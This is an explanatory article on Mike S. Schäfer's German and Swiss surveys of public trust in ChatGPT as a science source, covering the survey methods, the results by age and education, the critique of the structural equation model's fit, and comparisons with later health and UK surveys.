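# Mike S. Schäfer's surveys of public trust in ChatGPT as a source of science information

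## How the surveys measure trust in ChatGPT

Mike S. Schäfer is a communication researcher and professor at the University of Zurich who studies how the public learns about science. Since 2023, part of that work has dealt with generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. The central study, *Trust in science, trust in ChatGPT?* (Schäfer, Kremer and colleagues, 2024), used a telephone survey of 1,037 people in Germany to compare their trust in "programs such as ChatGPT" with their trust in science. The survey took place in August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. Schäfer also co-heads a Swiss survey that included questions about AI in 2025.

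Both surveys belong to research on science communication, which covers public communication from and about science whose audience includes non-experts. Trust matters in this field because many people have no direct contact with science and learn about it through intermediaries such as the news, public events and social media. Someone who trusts scientists may still disbelieve a finding if they distrust the newspaper that reports it, so researchers study trust in intermediaries separately. Schäfer and colleagues note that, until recently, this research dealt mostly with news and social media.

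Chatbots have become another such intermediary. Nicole Hillebrand, who co-leads a German task force on AI in science communication, described how they differ from search engines in *KI als Vermittlungsinstanz zwischen Wissenschaft und Öffentlichkeit* (Resch-Esser, 2026). A conventional search engine returned a list of results and left the user to choose a source. An AI system selects, weighs and condenses the material into one answer, so the user hands over part of the checking as well as the searching. People can also get these answers without seeking out a chatbot. In *KI scheint vor allem die Rolle der Übersetzerin zu spielen* (Resch-Esser, 2026), Miriam Nagels of the organisation Wissenschaft im Dialog pointed out that search engines now have AI built in, so its answers are among the first things a user gets.

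### The two surveys and the people behind them

The German answers come from the German Science Barometer, a representative survey of attitudes to science that Wissenschaft im Dialog ("science in dialogue") has run since 2014. Germany's main science organisations founded this non-profit company in 2000, according to Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2024* (2024), and it helps researchers communicate with the public. Its staff write the questionnaire for each edition with an international advisory board of researchers. They keep some questions from earlier years to track trends and add new ones on a current topic, which in 2023 was generative AI.

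The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, a foundation, and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German research organisation, paid for the 2023 edition. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2025* (2025) lists both in its acknowledgements, along with a second foundation, the Klaus Tschira Stiftung.

Science Barometer Switzerland is a separate, less frequent series that the University of Zurich has run every three years since 2016. The university funds it together with the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, the ETH Board (which oversees the federal institutes of technology), the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Gebert Rüf Foundation. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) lists the survey's three co-heads as Schäfer, Julia Metag of the University of Münster and Niels G. Mede, an assistant professor at Wageningen University in the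 Netherlands.

Mede also co-wrote the 2024 paper on Germany with Schäfer, Bastian Kremer and Liliann Fischer. Kremer and Fischer work, or worked at the time of the survey, for Wissenschaft im Dialog. Kremer heads the German Science Barometer project. Fischer was the organisation's head of quality and transfer when the 2023 results came out, and later led the programme that includes the survey. Schäfer sat on the survey's advisory board, according to Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Skepsis gegenüber ChatGPT bei der Wiedergabe wissenschaftlicher Inhalte* (2023).

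Three of the four authors had close ties to the survey they analysed, and therefore knew it well but were not independent judges of it. The four published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the analysis. They describe the paper as a secondary analysis, since they had to use questions from a general survey of attitudes to science and could not measure everything in as much detail as they would have liked.

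### What counts as trust

AI researchers commonly define trust as a user's attitude that a system will help them achieve certain goals. Schäfer and colleagues wanted a narrower definition and adapted one from journalism research. In their definition, trust in generative AI as a science source is the user's confidence that the tool and its products provide "accurate, relevant, and balanced information on scientific issues".

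The same person may trust ChatGPT to different degrees under the two definitions. A pupil who needs a passable essay on vaccines by tomorrow may trust ChatGPT completely in the first sense, since it will surely deliver an essay, but hardly at all in the second. The narrower definition judges the information itself rather than the user's satisfaction with it. It also allows trust in a chatbot to be compared, at least in principle, with trust in a newspaper or a television programme.

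### The 2023 interviews

The market research company Kantar carried out the interviews from 22 to 24 August 2023, as part of a longer survey that also covered other topics. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2023* (2023) describes the procedure. The target population was German speakers aged 14 and over living in private households in Germany. Kantar drew telephone numbers at random from a national sample that includes unlisted ones, and reached about 80 per cent of respondents on a landline and 20 per cent on a mobile. In landline households, Kantar also chose the person to interview at random. It did not do this for mobiles, because almost every mobile has a single user.

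The survey mode, or the way researchers collect answers, can affect what people answer. On the telephone, respondents usually hear each question once and answer aloud to a stranger. Online or on paper, they can reread the question and answer with nobody listening. Telephone questions also need to be easy to follow by ear, so Wissenschaft im Dialog kept its questions short and simple and even dropped the gender-neutral German it otherwise uses. Neither barometer used the telephone in 2025, which complicates comparison over time.

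A telephone sample never matches the population exactly, so pollsters usually weight the answers. If people under 30 made up 10 per cent of the interviews but 20 per cent of the population, each of their answers would count double, and answers from over-represented groups would count for less. Kantar weighted in two steps. It first corrected for unequal chances of selection, since someone with several telephone numbers is easier to reach and someone in a large household is less likely to be picked. It then adjusted the sample to match the population by federal state, size of town, gender, age, occupation, schooling and household size. Weighting works well only to the extent that people who answer the phone resemble people of the same age and schooling who don't. If the few young people on landlines are unusual, weighting gives their unusual answers more influence on the results.

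Chance error remains even in a well-weighted sample. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,037 respondents, the margin of error for a share of 50 per cent is about 3 percentage points either way. Wissenschaft im Dialog gives 3.1 points for a share of that size and 1.4 points for a share of 5 per cent. The margin is larger for subgroups, reaching 8 points for a group of 150 people. Weighting tends to widen it further, and the formula does not account for errors caused by question wording.

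The wording of the questions is in Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Fragebogen zum Wissenschaftsbarometer 2023* (2023), the German questionnaire. The questions on AI came late in the science part of the interview, after those on interest in science, trust in science, and science and politics. Interviewers first told respondents that programs such as ChatGPT can summarise long scientific treatises or explain complicated content in simple terms, and that the resulting text is hard to distinguish from a person's. Then they asked whether the respondent had heard of such programs before. Whatever the answer, they moved on to two lists of statements.

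No established scale for attitudes to generative AI in science communication existed yet. Schäfer and colleagues describe how the statements came instead from the scholarly and public debate, with its main arguments for and against. In translation from the German, the first list runs:

*It is positive that, with programs such as ChatGPT, one can …*

- get a greatly simplified explanation of complex matters from science and research
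- produce texts in the style of scientific articles within a very short time
- converse about science and research as if with a real person
- ask for examples and put follow-up questions when something about a scientific topic is unclear

The second list followed directly:

*It is concerning that programs such as ChatGPT …*

- make it harder to tell whether a person or a program wrote scientific content
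- cannot check the sources of information on scientific topics as thoroughly as a person can
- sometimes also reproduce false information on scientific topics
- can increase the spread of false information about scientific topics

(In the English table that Schäfer and colleagues published, the third of these concerns breaks off after the word "ChatGPT". The German questionnaire has it in full.)

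Last came the main question: *And quite generally, how far do you personally trust programs such as ChatGPT in reproducing scientific content?*

Respondents answered on five-point scales. For the two lists, the scales ran from full agreement to none. For the main question, the options were "trust completely", "rather trust", "undecided", "rather not trust" and "do not trust". The German form numbers these from 1 for complete trust, but Schäfer and colleagues reversed the order, so a higher number in their paper means more trust. Their English label for the bottom of the scale, "completely distrust", is a little stronger than the *vertraue nicht* ("do not trust") that German respondents heard, because a person can withhold trust from a tool without actively distrusting it.

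### What the wording can and cannot capture

The phrase "programs such as ChatGPT" refers to a whole class of software by its best-known member. This was sensible in a telephone interview in 2023, when few people could have told one chatbot from another. But the programs differ, for instance in how transparent they are about the way they work, and Schäfer and colleagues list these differences among the topics for later research. Because respondents were asked about the class as a whole, their answers don't show whether people would trust a program that links to its sources more than one that gives none.

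The phrase "reproducing scientific content" also narrows the question. The German noun is *Wiedergabe*, which covers rendering and relaying as well as exact reproduction. The wording presents the chatbot as a messenger, which suits a study of intermediaries. Interviewers did not ask whether people would trust a chatbot to weigh conflicting studies or to apply a finding to their own illness. The main question also did not mention accuracy, relevance or balance, so each respondent had to decide what trust meant. The two lists of statements supply only part of a definition. The statements about sources and false information concern accuracy, but none deals with balance. The four positive statements are mostly about convenience, and someone can welcome a simple explanation while doubting that it is right. Convenience is closer to the general, goal-based idea of trust that Schäfer and colleagues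 had set aside.

The first list also contains only statements favourable to chatbots, and the second only unfavourable ones. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so survey researchers often mix favourable and unfavourable statements. In these surveys, a person with that tendency would appear both enthusiastic and worried. Having one list of each kind gives some protection, but the level of agreement within each list is probably somewhat too high. The third concern also presents as fact that the programs sometimes reproduce false information. A respondent who disagreed may have doubted this, or accepted it and not minded.

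The order of the questions may matter more. Interviewers shuffled the statements within each list, but the questionnaire has no instruction to shuffle the lists themselves or to move the main question. Everyone therefore heard four reasons for concern immediately before saying how far they trusted the programs, and one of those reasons used the German verb *wiedergeben*, from which the noun in the main question derives. This could have lowered the trust they reported, but the size of any effect is impossible to tell because no part of the sample answered the main question without hearing the lists first.

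Interviewers asked "How much do you trust science and research?" before they read out any reasons to trust or distrust scientists, and asked about trust in ChatGPT afterwards. Both questions offered the same five answers, and the title of the 2024 paper compares the two results. The comparison is imperfect because of the question order and because a chatbot passes on knowledge that science produces. Trust in newspapers or television when they report on science would be a closer comparison, but the 2023 questionnaire has no question on that.

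People with little basis for an opinion are hard to identify in the data. Interviewers could record "don't know" but did not read it out as an option, so someone who had never heard of ChatGPT could more easily choose "undecided", which was offered. The middle of the scale may therefore include both people who were torn after thinking about the matter and people who had not thought about it.

The largest gap is that interviewers asked whether people had heard of such programs but never whether they had used one. An earlier question, on how people inform themselves about science online, offered eight channels, from Wikipedia to messenger services, but not chatbots. Wissenschaft im Dialog later described the 2023 data as covering the use of generative AI for scientific content, but the questionnaire does not support that description. The statistical analysis in the 2024 paper therefore has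 no measure of use, and it also leaves out the question on having heard of the programs. Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with experience of generative AI trusted it more, and they say a fuller model should include prior experience. Without it, a weekly user who had found several mistakes in ChatGPT's answers and someone who had just heard of it for the first time from the interviewer could both answer "rather not trust" and look the same in the data.

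## What Germans answered in 2023 and how the authors explain it

In August 2023, 17 per cent of people in Germany trusted programs such as ChatGPT to reproduce scientific content, 36 per cent were undecided and 46 per cent did not trust them. In the same interviews, 56 per cent trusted science and research, 31 per cent were undecided and 13 per cent did not trust them. Schäfer and colleagues report average trust of 2.55 for ChatGPT and 3.58 for science on a five-point scale, where 5 means complete trust. Wissenschaft im Dialog reported that the share who trusted science had fallen from 62 per cent the year before.

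Schäfer and colleagues put trust in ChatGPT at 17 per cent in the results section of their paper but at 13 per cent in the discussion. The original tables from Wissenschaft im Dialog support the higher figure. In them, 3 per cent trusted the programs completely and 13 per cent "rather" trusted them, and the unrounded shares add up to about 17 per cent (the press release has 16). The 13 in the discussion may leave out the people with complete trust, or it may be a copying error, since the sentence before it gives 13 per cent as the share who did not trust science. The tables also count the 5 per cent who answered "don't know", so they show slightly fewer people undecided (34 per cent) or without trust (44 per cent) than the paper does.

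The sampling error for the 17 per cent is about plus or minus 2.3 percentage points, much smaller than the 39-point gap between ChatGPT and science. Unfamiliarity is a bigger reason for caution. According to Wissenschaft im Dialog, 36 per cent of respondents had never heard of programs like ChatGPT before the interview. Since 5 per cent answered "don't know" to the question on trust, at least 31 per cent of the sample rated software they had just learned about from the interviewer.

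### Benefits and concerns

Respondents liked ChatGPT better for explaining science than for conversing or writing about it. Half welcomed being able to get greatly simplified explanations of complex matters, and 48 per cent welcomed being able to ask for examples and ask follow-up questions. Only 32 per cent welcomed being able to converse about science as if with a real person, and only 31 per cent welcomed being able to produce texts in a scientific style quickly. Schäfer and colleagues point out that some scholars regard humanlike conversation as a great advantage of these tools, but that the German public did not seem to agree.

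Agreement with the concerns was higher and more even. It ranged from 57 per cent for the weaker checking of sources to 61 per cent for the false information that the programs sometimes reproduce. The other two concerns, about telling human from machine authorship and about the spread of false information, each drew 59 per cent. (The paper's percentages are again slightly higher, and average 43 per cent for the benefits and 63 per cent for the concerns.)

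These concerns don't fully explain the lack of trust. Among people aged 60 and over, 49 per cent worried about false information, compared with 80 per cent of those in their forties, yet both groups had similarly little trust in ChatGPT. Many older respondents may have withheld trust because they didn't know the programs rather than because of a particular fault they had in mind.

### Differences by age and education

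The table combines the original figures for ChatGPT with those for science. Percentages are of the whole group, including people who answered "don't know".

| Group | Respondents | Trust ChatGPT | Do not trust ChatGPT | Trust science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14–29 | 166 | 45 | 27 | 76 |
| Aged 30–39 | 132 | 17 | 46 | 66 |
| Aged 40–49 | 145 | 10 | 49 | 61 |
| Aged 50–59 | 193 | 12 | 52 | 51 |
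| Aged 60 and over | 400 | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Lower schooling | 319 | 8 | 48 | 31 |
| Middle schooling | 316 | 22 | 45 | 52 |
| Higher schooling | 344 | 13 | 45 | 79 |

Excluding "don't know" answers, 46 per cent of the youngest group trust ChatGPT, compared with 10 to 17 per cent in each of the other groups, matching the paper's figures. The youngest group is small, so its margin of error is about 7.6 points, which gives a range of roughly 37 to 53 per cent. The 28-point difference between this group and people in their thirties has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

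Among respondents under 30, 41 per cent "rather" trusted ChatGPT and only 4 per cent trusted it completely. Among school pupils, 61 per cent trusted it, but the survey included only 59 pupils. If all of them were under 30, about 36 per cent of the other respondents under 30 trusted ChatGPT, which is still twice the share among people in their thirties.

Trust in science declined gradually with age, whereas trust in ChatGPT dropped sharply around age 30 and then stayed low. People with the most schooling trusted science far more than anyone else did, but they trusted ChatGPT less than people with a middle level of schooling did. In households with less than 1,500 euros a month, 22 per cent trusted ChatGPT, compared with 11 per cent in those with 3,500 euros or more.

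### The model from Alberta

To explain who trusts ChatGPT, Schäfer and colleagues adapted a model from *Causal or spurious?* (Roberts, Schroeder and colleagues, 2013), which used a 2006 online survey of 1,217 people in Alberta, Canada. Earlier research had found that people who know more about science also trust it more. Roberts and colleagues wanted to know whether knowledge produces the trust, or whether the link is spurious because something else, such as a liking for science, is related to both.

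They used a structural equation model, which estimates links among background traits and latent constructs. A latent construct is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from answers to several questions. The Canadian model separated trust in science in general from trust in specific technologies, such as genetically modified food and nuclear power. Schäfer and colleagues put generative AI in the place of those technologies. Their version has four steps:

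1. Gender, age, education, income and city size influence three attitudes to science.
2. These attitudes are perceived knowledge (how well informed people feel), perceived benefit (whether science helps them and society) and personal attachment (interest in science and contact with it, up to working in research).
3. The three attitudes influence trust in science, which the model infers from the general trust question and from people's agreement with reasons to trust or distrust scientists.
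4. Trust in science and trust in generative AI influence each other. The model infers trust in generative AI from the main question on ChatGPT, the average rating of the four benefits and the average rating of the four concerns.

Most of the links from attitudes to trust differed between the two countries, but those between the two kinds of trust did not.

| Link | Alberta, 2006 | Germany, 2023 |
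|---|---|---|
| Perceived knowledge → trust in science | No significant effect | Slight positive effect |
| Perceived benefit → trust in science | Positive effect | Strong positive effect |
| Personal attachment → trust in science | Strongest predictor | No significant effect |
| Trust in science → trust in the technology | Large positive effect | Comparatively strong positive effect |
| Trust in the technology → trust in science | No significant effect | No significant effect |

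Among the background traits, education mattered most in Germany. People with post-secondary education, younger people and those with higher incomes saw more benefit in science and felt more attached to it, though the effect of age was weaker. Men and people with post-secondary education felt slightly better informed. City size had no significant effect on any of the three attitudes. In Alberta, gender affected all three, while income affected none.

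Schäfer and colleagues suggest that these differences may come from the different settings or from "slightly different variables". The variables for personal attachment differed substantially. The Alberta measure seems to have drawn on six statements about science classes, such as that everybody should learn science at school, while the German one combined interest in four fields of research with contact with scientists.

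Both the Canadian and German surveys asked people to rate how well informed they felt. The Canadian study by Roberts and colleagues asked for ratings on seven topics, and the German survey asked for one rating about science news in general. The measures were therefore more similar than the German paper suggests when its discussion refers to a "more detailed quiz" in the Canadian study, which did not test knowledge.

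### Why low trust in ChatGPT can still rise with trust in science

Germans trusted science much more than ChatGPT, but those who trusted science more also tended to trust ChatGPT more. Both can be true because a correlation depends on how far each person's answers lie above or below the average for each question, so the gap between the two averages doesn't affect it. For example, if three people rate their trust in science at 5, 4 and 3, and their trust in ChatGPT at 4, 3 and 2, each trusts ChatGPT less than science, but those who trust science more also trust ChatGPT more.

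A positive association also doesn't mean that people who trust science tend to trust ChatGPT. Answers to the two questions had similar standard deviations (1.05 and 1.06). If the correlation were 0.5, a figure used only for illustration, someone with complete trust in science would have a predicted score of about 3.3 for ChatGPT, barely above "undecided".

### How well the model fits

Fit indices measure how closely the model as a whole reproduces the patterns in the data, which matters when deciding whether to rely on the estimated links. Schäfer and colleagues report a chi-square of 559.5 with 111 degrees of freedom, based on 677 respondents.

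The degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances the model has to reproduce minus the number of quantities the software can adjust. The model's 13 measures of attitudes and five background traits give 156 variances and covariances to reproduce. The four steps above contain 20 links, and another 25 adjustable quantities describe how the questions measure the constructs. Subtracting these 45 from 156 leaves 111, which matches the reported figure and indicates that the model has no further links, such as a direct one from age to trust in generative AI.

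If the model were correct, chi-square would probably be within about 30 of 111. The actual value is five times as high, and the probability of a value this large would be below 0.001 if the model were correct. This significant result counts against the model, because the hypothesis being tested is that the model reproduces the data exactly. Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless list it as evidence of "an acceptable global fit". The usual defence is that chi-square grows with the sample, so even trivial errors become significant in a large survey.

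RMSEA, which stands for root mean square error of approximation, corrects for this by dividing the excess by the degrees of freedom and the sample size:

RMSEA = √((559.5 − 111) / (111 × 676)) = √(448.5 / 75,036) ≈ 0.077

This agrees with the published value. Lower values are better, and many researchers accept values up to 0.08. The German paper cites the stricter cut-offs that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler proposed in 1999, which set the limit at about 0.06. Their limit for SRMR, a summary of the gaps between actual and predicted correlations, is about 0.08. SRMR was 0.085 here.

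The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compare the model with a baseline in which the attitude measures are unrelated to each other and to the background traits. The CFI was 0.759, so the model removed about 76 per cent of the baseline's misfit. The TLI, which penalises models with more adjustable quantities, was 0.689. Both fall short of the value of about 0.95 that Hu and Bentler recommend, and of the older, more lenient standard of 0.90. In *Assessing Trust in Science*, Steger and Schütz reached a CFI of 0.997 with a four-question scale, but four similar questions are much easier to fit than a chain of 18 variables.

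Schäfer and colleagues call their fit indices "only mediocre" and acknowledge that CFI and TLI miss the cut-offs. Both indices are lower when survey answers correlate only weakly, because the baseline model then already fits fairly well. The published values imply an RMSEA of about 0.14 for the baseline, so even a model with a good RMSEA of 0.05 would have a TLI of only about 0.87. Weak correlations therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

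The paper's explanation is that some variables may be of little use. The answers by subgroup suggest more specific problems. Trust in ChatGPT drops most around age 30, but in the model age can affect that trust only through attitudes to science, which change more gradually. In the model, richer people also see more benefit in science, which raises their trust in science and then their trust in generative AI, but richer respondents actually trusted ChatGPT less.

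It also looks doubtful that trust in generative AI is a single attitude. If it were, people who agreed more with the benefits should have agreed less with the concerns. But respondents with the most schooling agreed more often with most of the benefits and all of the concerns. For example, 73 per cent of them agreed with the concern about false information, compared with 45 per cent of those with the least schooling.

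The software also estimated a negative variance for the benefits rating. Variance can't be negative, so Schäfer and colleagues restricted it to between 0 and 0.5. Such estimates can arise when the best-fitting solution implies a correlation above 1 between a measure and the construct. The construct may therefore reflect approval of ChatGPT's conveniences more than the trust people expressed in the main question.

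The model also covers only 677 of the 1,037 respondents. The paper does not explain why, but 22 per cent of respondents did not state their income, and the software probably dropped anyone with a missing answer. If so, it would also have dropped people who answered "don't know" about ChatGPT.

The analysis used no weights. Schäfer and colleagues say that statisticians disagree about weighting such models, and that their own aim was to study relationships between variables rather than estimate national shares. They tried weighted versions and a simpler model, but these fitted the data clearly worse, so they discarded them.

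### Is trust in science a gateway?

Schäfer and colleagues infer from the two links between the kinds of trust that trust in science "serves as a gateway" to trust in generative AI, while trust in generative AI does not benefit trust in science. The first claim is plausible because ChatGPT was nine months old at the time of the survey, and most adults had formed their views of science long before it existed. But trust in ChatGPT had hardly had time to change anyone's view of science, which weakens the second claim.

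The statistics cannot show whether trust in science affects trust in generative AI or the reverse, because each respondent was interviewed only once and a correlation is the same in both directions. Estimating the two effects separately requires a variable that changes one kind of trust without directly changing the other. For the effect of trust in science, that variable is the perceived benefit of research, which the model assumes influences trust in generative AI only through trust in science. This assumption is questionable, because someone who thinks research improves life may welcome new technology for the same reason.

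The model has no comparable variable for estimating the reverse effect, because trust in generative AI depends only on trust in science in the model. The estimate therefore assumes that all outside influences on the two kinds of trust are unrelated. This assumption would be false if some people are more trusting in general, or if age has a direct effect. Finding no reverse effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Schäfer and colleagues suggest adding prior experience with chatbots to the model, which could help because such experience might change trust in ChatGPT without directly affecting trust in science.

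The Canadian result offers some support, because Roberts and colleagues found the same one-way pattern 17 years earlier with other technologies. But Schäfer and colleagues copied the structure of the Canadian model almost exactly, so agreement between the two studies cannot test the assumptions they share.

The comparison by schooling also limits how much the gateway can explain. From middle to higher schooling, trust in science rises from 52 to 79 per cent, while trust in ChatGPT falls from 22 to 13 per cent. This doesn't refute the claim, since within each group people who trust science more may still trust ChatGPT more. But some people may distrust chatbots because they trust science and care whether its findings are reported accurately. To find out which kind of trust affects the other, researchers would need to interview the same people several times and see which changes first, or raise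 one kind of trust in an experiment and measure the other.

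## Who uses chatbots for science, and how trust compares in later surveys

In the summer of 2025, two years after the German interviews, Schäfer, Metag and Mede asked people in Switzerland similar questions. Of those who answered, 14 per cent had high trust in science information from AI applications such as ChatGPT, 39 per cent chose the middle of the scale and 47 per cent had low trust. Trust in science was again far higher, at 60 per cent.

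These shares are close to those from Germany in 2023, but the Swiss respondents knew the software much better. More than a third of the German respondents had never heard of programs like ChatGPT, while 70 per cent of the Swiss respondents had used one. Unfamiliarity is therefore probably not the only reason for low trust.

### The Swiss survey of 2025

Earlier editions of Science Barometer Switzerland were telephone surveys. For the 2025 edition, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office randomly selected 7,370 people from its population register data, and the polling institute gfs.bern invited them by letter to complete an online questionnaire. Those who did not respond received a reminder and could answer on paper instead. Between 13 June and 10 July, 1,548 people responded, a response rate of 21 per cent (Wissenschaftsbarometer Schweiz, 2025).

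A register covers people a telephone sample can miss, but four in five of those invited did not take part. The weighting corrects for gender, age, language region, canton, type of settlement and education, but not for interest in science. People who like science may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If so, the 60 per cent is somewhat too high.

A random half of the sample received the AI questions, and between 597 and 796 people answered each one. The brochure gives a 95 per cent margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points for these questions, which seems too small. The usual formula gives about 3.5 points for a share of 46 per cent among 796 people, and more for a smaller group.

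The question on trust, in translation, was: *How high is your trust in information about science and research that you receive from AI applications such as ChatGPT?* Respondents also said how often they had used such programs themselves. The table gives the answers in per cent. The scale runs from 1 ("never" or "very low") to 5 ("very often" or "very high").

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
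| Own use of programs such as ChatGPT | 30 | 21 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| Trust in science information from AI | 19 | 28 | 39 | 12 | 2 |

In summarising the first row, the University of Zurich said around a quarter of the public uses AI frequently. That figure counts only people who chose the top answer, and including those who chose the next answer raises it to 38 per cent.

The brochure does not break trust down by use, but the totals set some limits. Even if everyone with high trust were among the 38 per cent who use AI most, they would make up little more than a third of that group, so most frequent users do not have high trust in information about science from AI. Even if every non-user had low trust, about a quarter of users would have low trust too. Both limits are approximate because some people skipped questions.

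Use here means use for any purpose, including writing emails or planning a holiday. In a separate question, all respondents rated how often they come into contact with science through eleven types of media, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). AI applications ranked seventh, averaging about 2.6, level with video platforms and social networks and slightly ahead of radio. Television and newspapers led with about 3.2, and messaging services such as WhatsApp came last with 2.0.

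According to the brochure, younger people in particular use AI tools and video platforms for science. The brochure gives no figures for trust in AI by age, so it doesn't show whether trust in Switzerland also drops sharply around age 30, as it did in Germany.

Respondents also rated their own competence with AI. Average ratings by region ranged from 2.8 in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, to about 3.4 in the highest-scoring region, and people in cities felt more competent than people in the countryside. These ratings may reflect confidence as much as skill.

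The most popular statement about AI was a political one, *Switzerland needs its own AI applications in order to be independent of the USA and China* (in translation), and 71 per cent agreed with it. Fewer people, 44 per cent, agreed that dependence on foreign AI applications harms Swiss science. Mede described the combination of low trust and support for Swiss AI as "faith in Swiss innovative prowess" alongside healthy scepticism. However, someone can agree that Switzerland needs its own AI while doubting that it would build good AI. Nor does the result show whether people would trust a Swiss chatbot more as a source on science.

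### People who use ChatGPT for science

The Swiss brochure reports use and trust separately. Another team, led by Esther Greussing, compared the trust of users and non-users. In 2023 it surveyed 4,320 people online in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, and it ran a second round in 2024.

Using ChatGPT to look for science information became more common between the two rounds, though the level of use differed between countries. In all seven countries, these users trusted generative AI more than non-users did. They also understood better how it works and, with some exceptions, were more aware of its limits as a source of knowledge.

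That last result goes against the idea that people trust chatbots because they don't know that chatbots make mistakes. Someone who knows that ChatGPT can invent a reference may still trust it for a first explanation of how vaccines work, and check the details elsewhere. But the comparison does not show that using ChatGPT increases trust. People who already trusted it were probably more likely to start using it, and people who had bad experiences may have become non-users.

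The pattern also matters for interpreting the German model by Schäfer and colleagues, which does not include chatbot use. If people who trust science are also quicker to try new software, some of the apparent effect of trust in science may come from experience with chatbots.

### Health information in Germany in 2026

The 2026 German Science Barometer covered a narrower subject, where people get health information. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ärzte und anderes Fachpersonal wichtigste Informationsquelle zu medizinischen Fragen* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the 2,055 respondents named doctors, pharmacists and other medical staff. Health insurers were named by 50 per cent, family and friends by 47, and state health institutions by 34. Generative AI was named by 28 per cent, twice the share for alternative practitioners and four times the share for influencers.

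Roughly a quarter of people in Germany turn to AI for health information, though accounts of the exact figure differ. Miriam Nagels of Wissenschaft im Dialog put it at 25 per cent in an interview with Resch-Esser. The better-supported figure is 28 per cent, which Deutsches Ärzteblatt lists beside the results for other information sources. The same number appears in Ronzheimer's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026* (2026) and in an interview with the communication researcher Constanze Rossmann in Schröder's *Ein gesundes Misstrauen ist angebracht* (2026). The lower figure may be a slip, or it may count people who gave no answer.

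People who use chatbots for science are more often young and well educated. Ronzheimer reports that four in ten younger people use them this way. Nagels reported 40 per cent among people with high formal education and 16 per cent among those with low formal education. She found the gap interesting because users value AI for being easy to understand, which should help people with less schooling most. But in 2023, people with the most schooling were less likely to trust ChatGPT than those with a middle level. Education seems more clearly linked to use than to trust.

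Bastian Kremer, who heads the survey, set out the reasons people gave for using AI and medical staff as sources. The figures are percentages.

| Reason for using the source | Generative AI | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to access | 67 | 30 |
| Easy to understand | 63 | 45 |
| Trustworthy | 6 | 41 |

Kremer also said that being able to ask questions and discuss the answers was one of AI's main attractions, and compared AI to a translator who is always available. Rossmann, a professor at LMU Munich and a member of Germany's standing vaccination committee, said chatbots have an advantage in clarity because they adapt to the user's level of language. Health communicators have long wanted to tailor information to each person, but a leaflet or a television report cannot do this. She found it reassuring that people seem to know they should not fully trust the answers, and noted that this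 does not appear to stop them from using AI.

The 17 per cent figure from 2023 and the 6 per cent figure from 2026 come from different questions about AI, so they do not show that trust fell. Interviewers in 2023 asked everyone how far they trusted programs such as ChatGPT. The 6 per cent comes from a question about reasons for using a source, and a person can trust a source without giving trust as a reason for using it. For example, only 41 per cent named trustworthiness as a reason for using medical staff, but this does not mean that the other 59 per cent distrust their doctors. Kremer's statement that only 6 per cent "rated" AI as trustworthy is therefore too strong.

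The respondents probably differ too. A question about reasons makes sense only for people who use the source, about a quarter of the sample in the case of AI, whereas the 2023 figure covers both users and non-users. The subject also changed from science in general to health, where a wrong answer can do direct harm. The contrast between 6 per cent for AI and 41 per cent for medical staff is more informative, because both figures come from the same question in the same survey. It suggests that people choose AI mainly for convenience and clarity, and that trust is more often a reason for choosing medical staff.

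### The switch from telephone to online surveys

The German survey also switched from telephone interviews to an online panel, starting with the 2025 edition. Wissenschaft im Dialog (2025) warned that this limits some comparisons with earlier years. In that edition, 2,011 people responded between 4 and 18 July 2025, within days of the Swiss survey.

The two barometers moved online in different ways. The Swiss team invited people from a population register and offered a paper questionnaire to those who did not answer online. Wissenschaft im Dialog uses an online panel, which is normally a pool of people who have agreed in advance to take surveys. It says the new method makes its survey more representative, and the panel may well reach groups that rarely answer a landline. But it can also miss people who seldom go online, who are likely to be older and to have little experience with chatbots.

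Measured use of AI could therefore rise with the switch even if nobody's habits changed. The effect on trust is harder to predict. Leaving out people who are rarely online would probably raise it, since older respondents trusted ChatGPT least in 2023. But people may admit distrust more readily on a screen than to an interviewer. Researchers could separate such effects from real change by asking random groups the same questions at the same time, some by telephone and some online.

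### Chatbots compared with experts, search engines and the news

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) compares trust in chatbots with trust in other intermediaries, which the German questionnaire of 2023 did not allow. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. Each respondent was given two topics at random from a list of six and rated how far they trusted the accuracy of information on each topic from AI chatbots, experts in the field, friends and family, search engines, newspapers and television, and social media.

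Between 63 and 70 per cent trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" on climate change, health, elections, legal matters and public services, but only 38 per cent did on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more than chatbots. They trusted chatbots more than social media, newspapers and television.

The position of the news media in this order is striking because journalism has long been the main intermediary between science and the public. It also helps interpret the low German and Swiss figures, since people can trust a chatbot far less than science and still trust it more than the newspapers that report on science. Whether this is true in Germany or Switzerland is unknown, because views of the news media differ between countries.

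Search engines now show AI-written answers too, so a respondent who rated "Google" highly may have been thinking partly of those.

The British percentages are probably too high for the population as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a platform where people sign up to take part in online studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region but not by education or digital skill. In their sample, 59 per cent had a university degree and 93 per cent had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 study by the polling company Ipsos for the BBC in which 58 per cent of people in the UK had used one. About 68 per cent of their sample used chatbots weekly, compared with 35 per cent in the Ipsos study. If users trust chatbots more than non-users, as Greussing's team found, having too many users in the sample will make trust look higher than it is.

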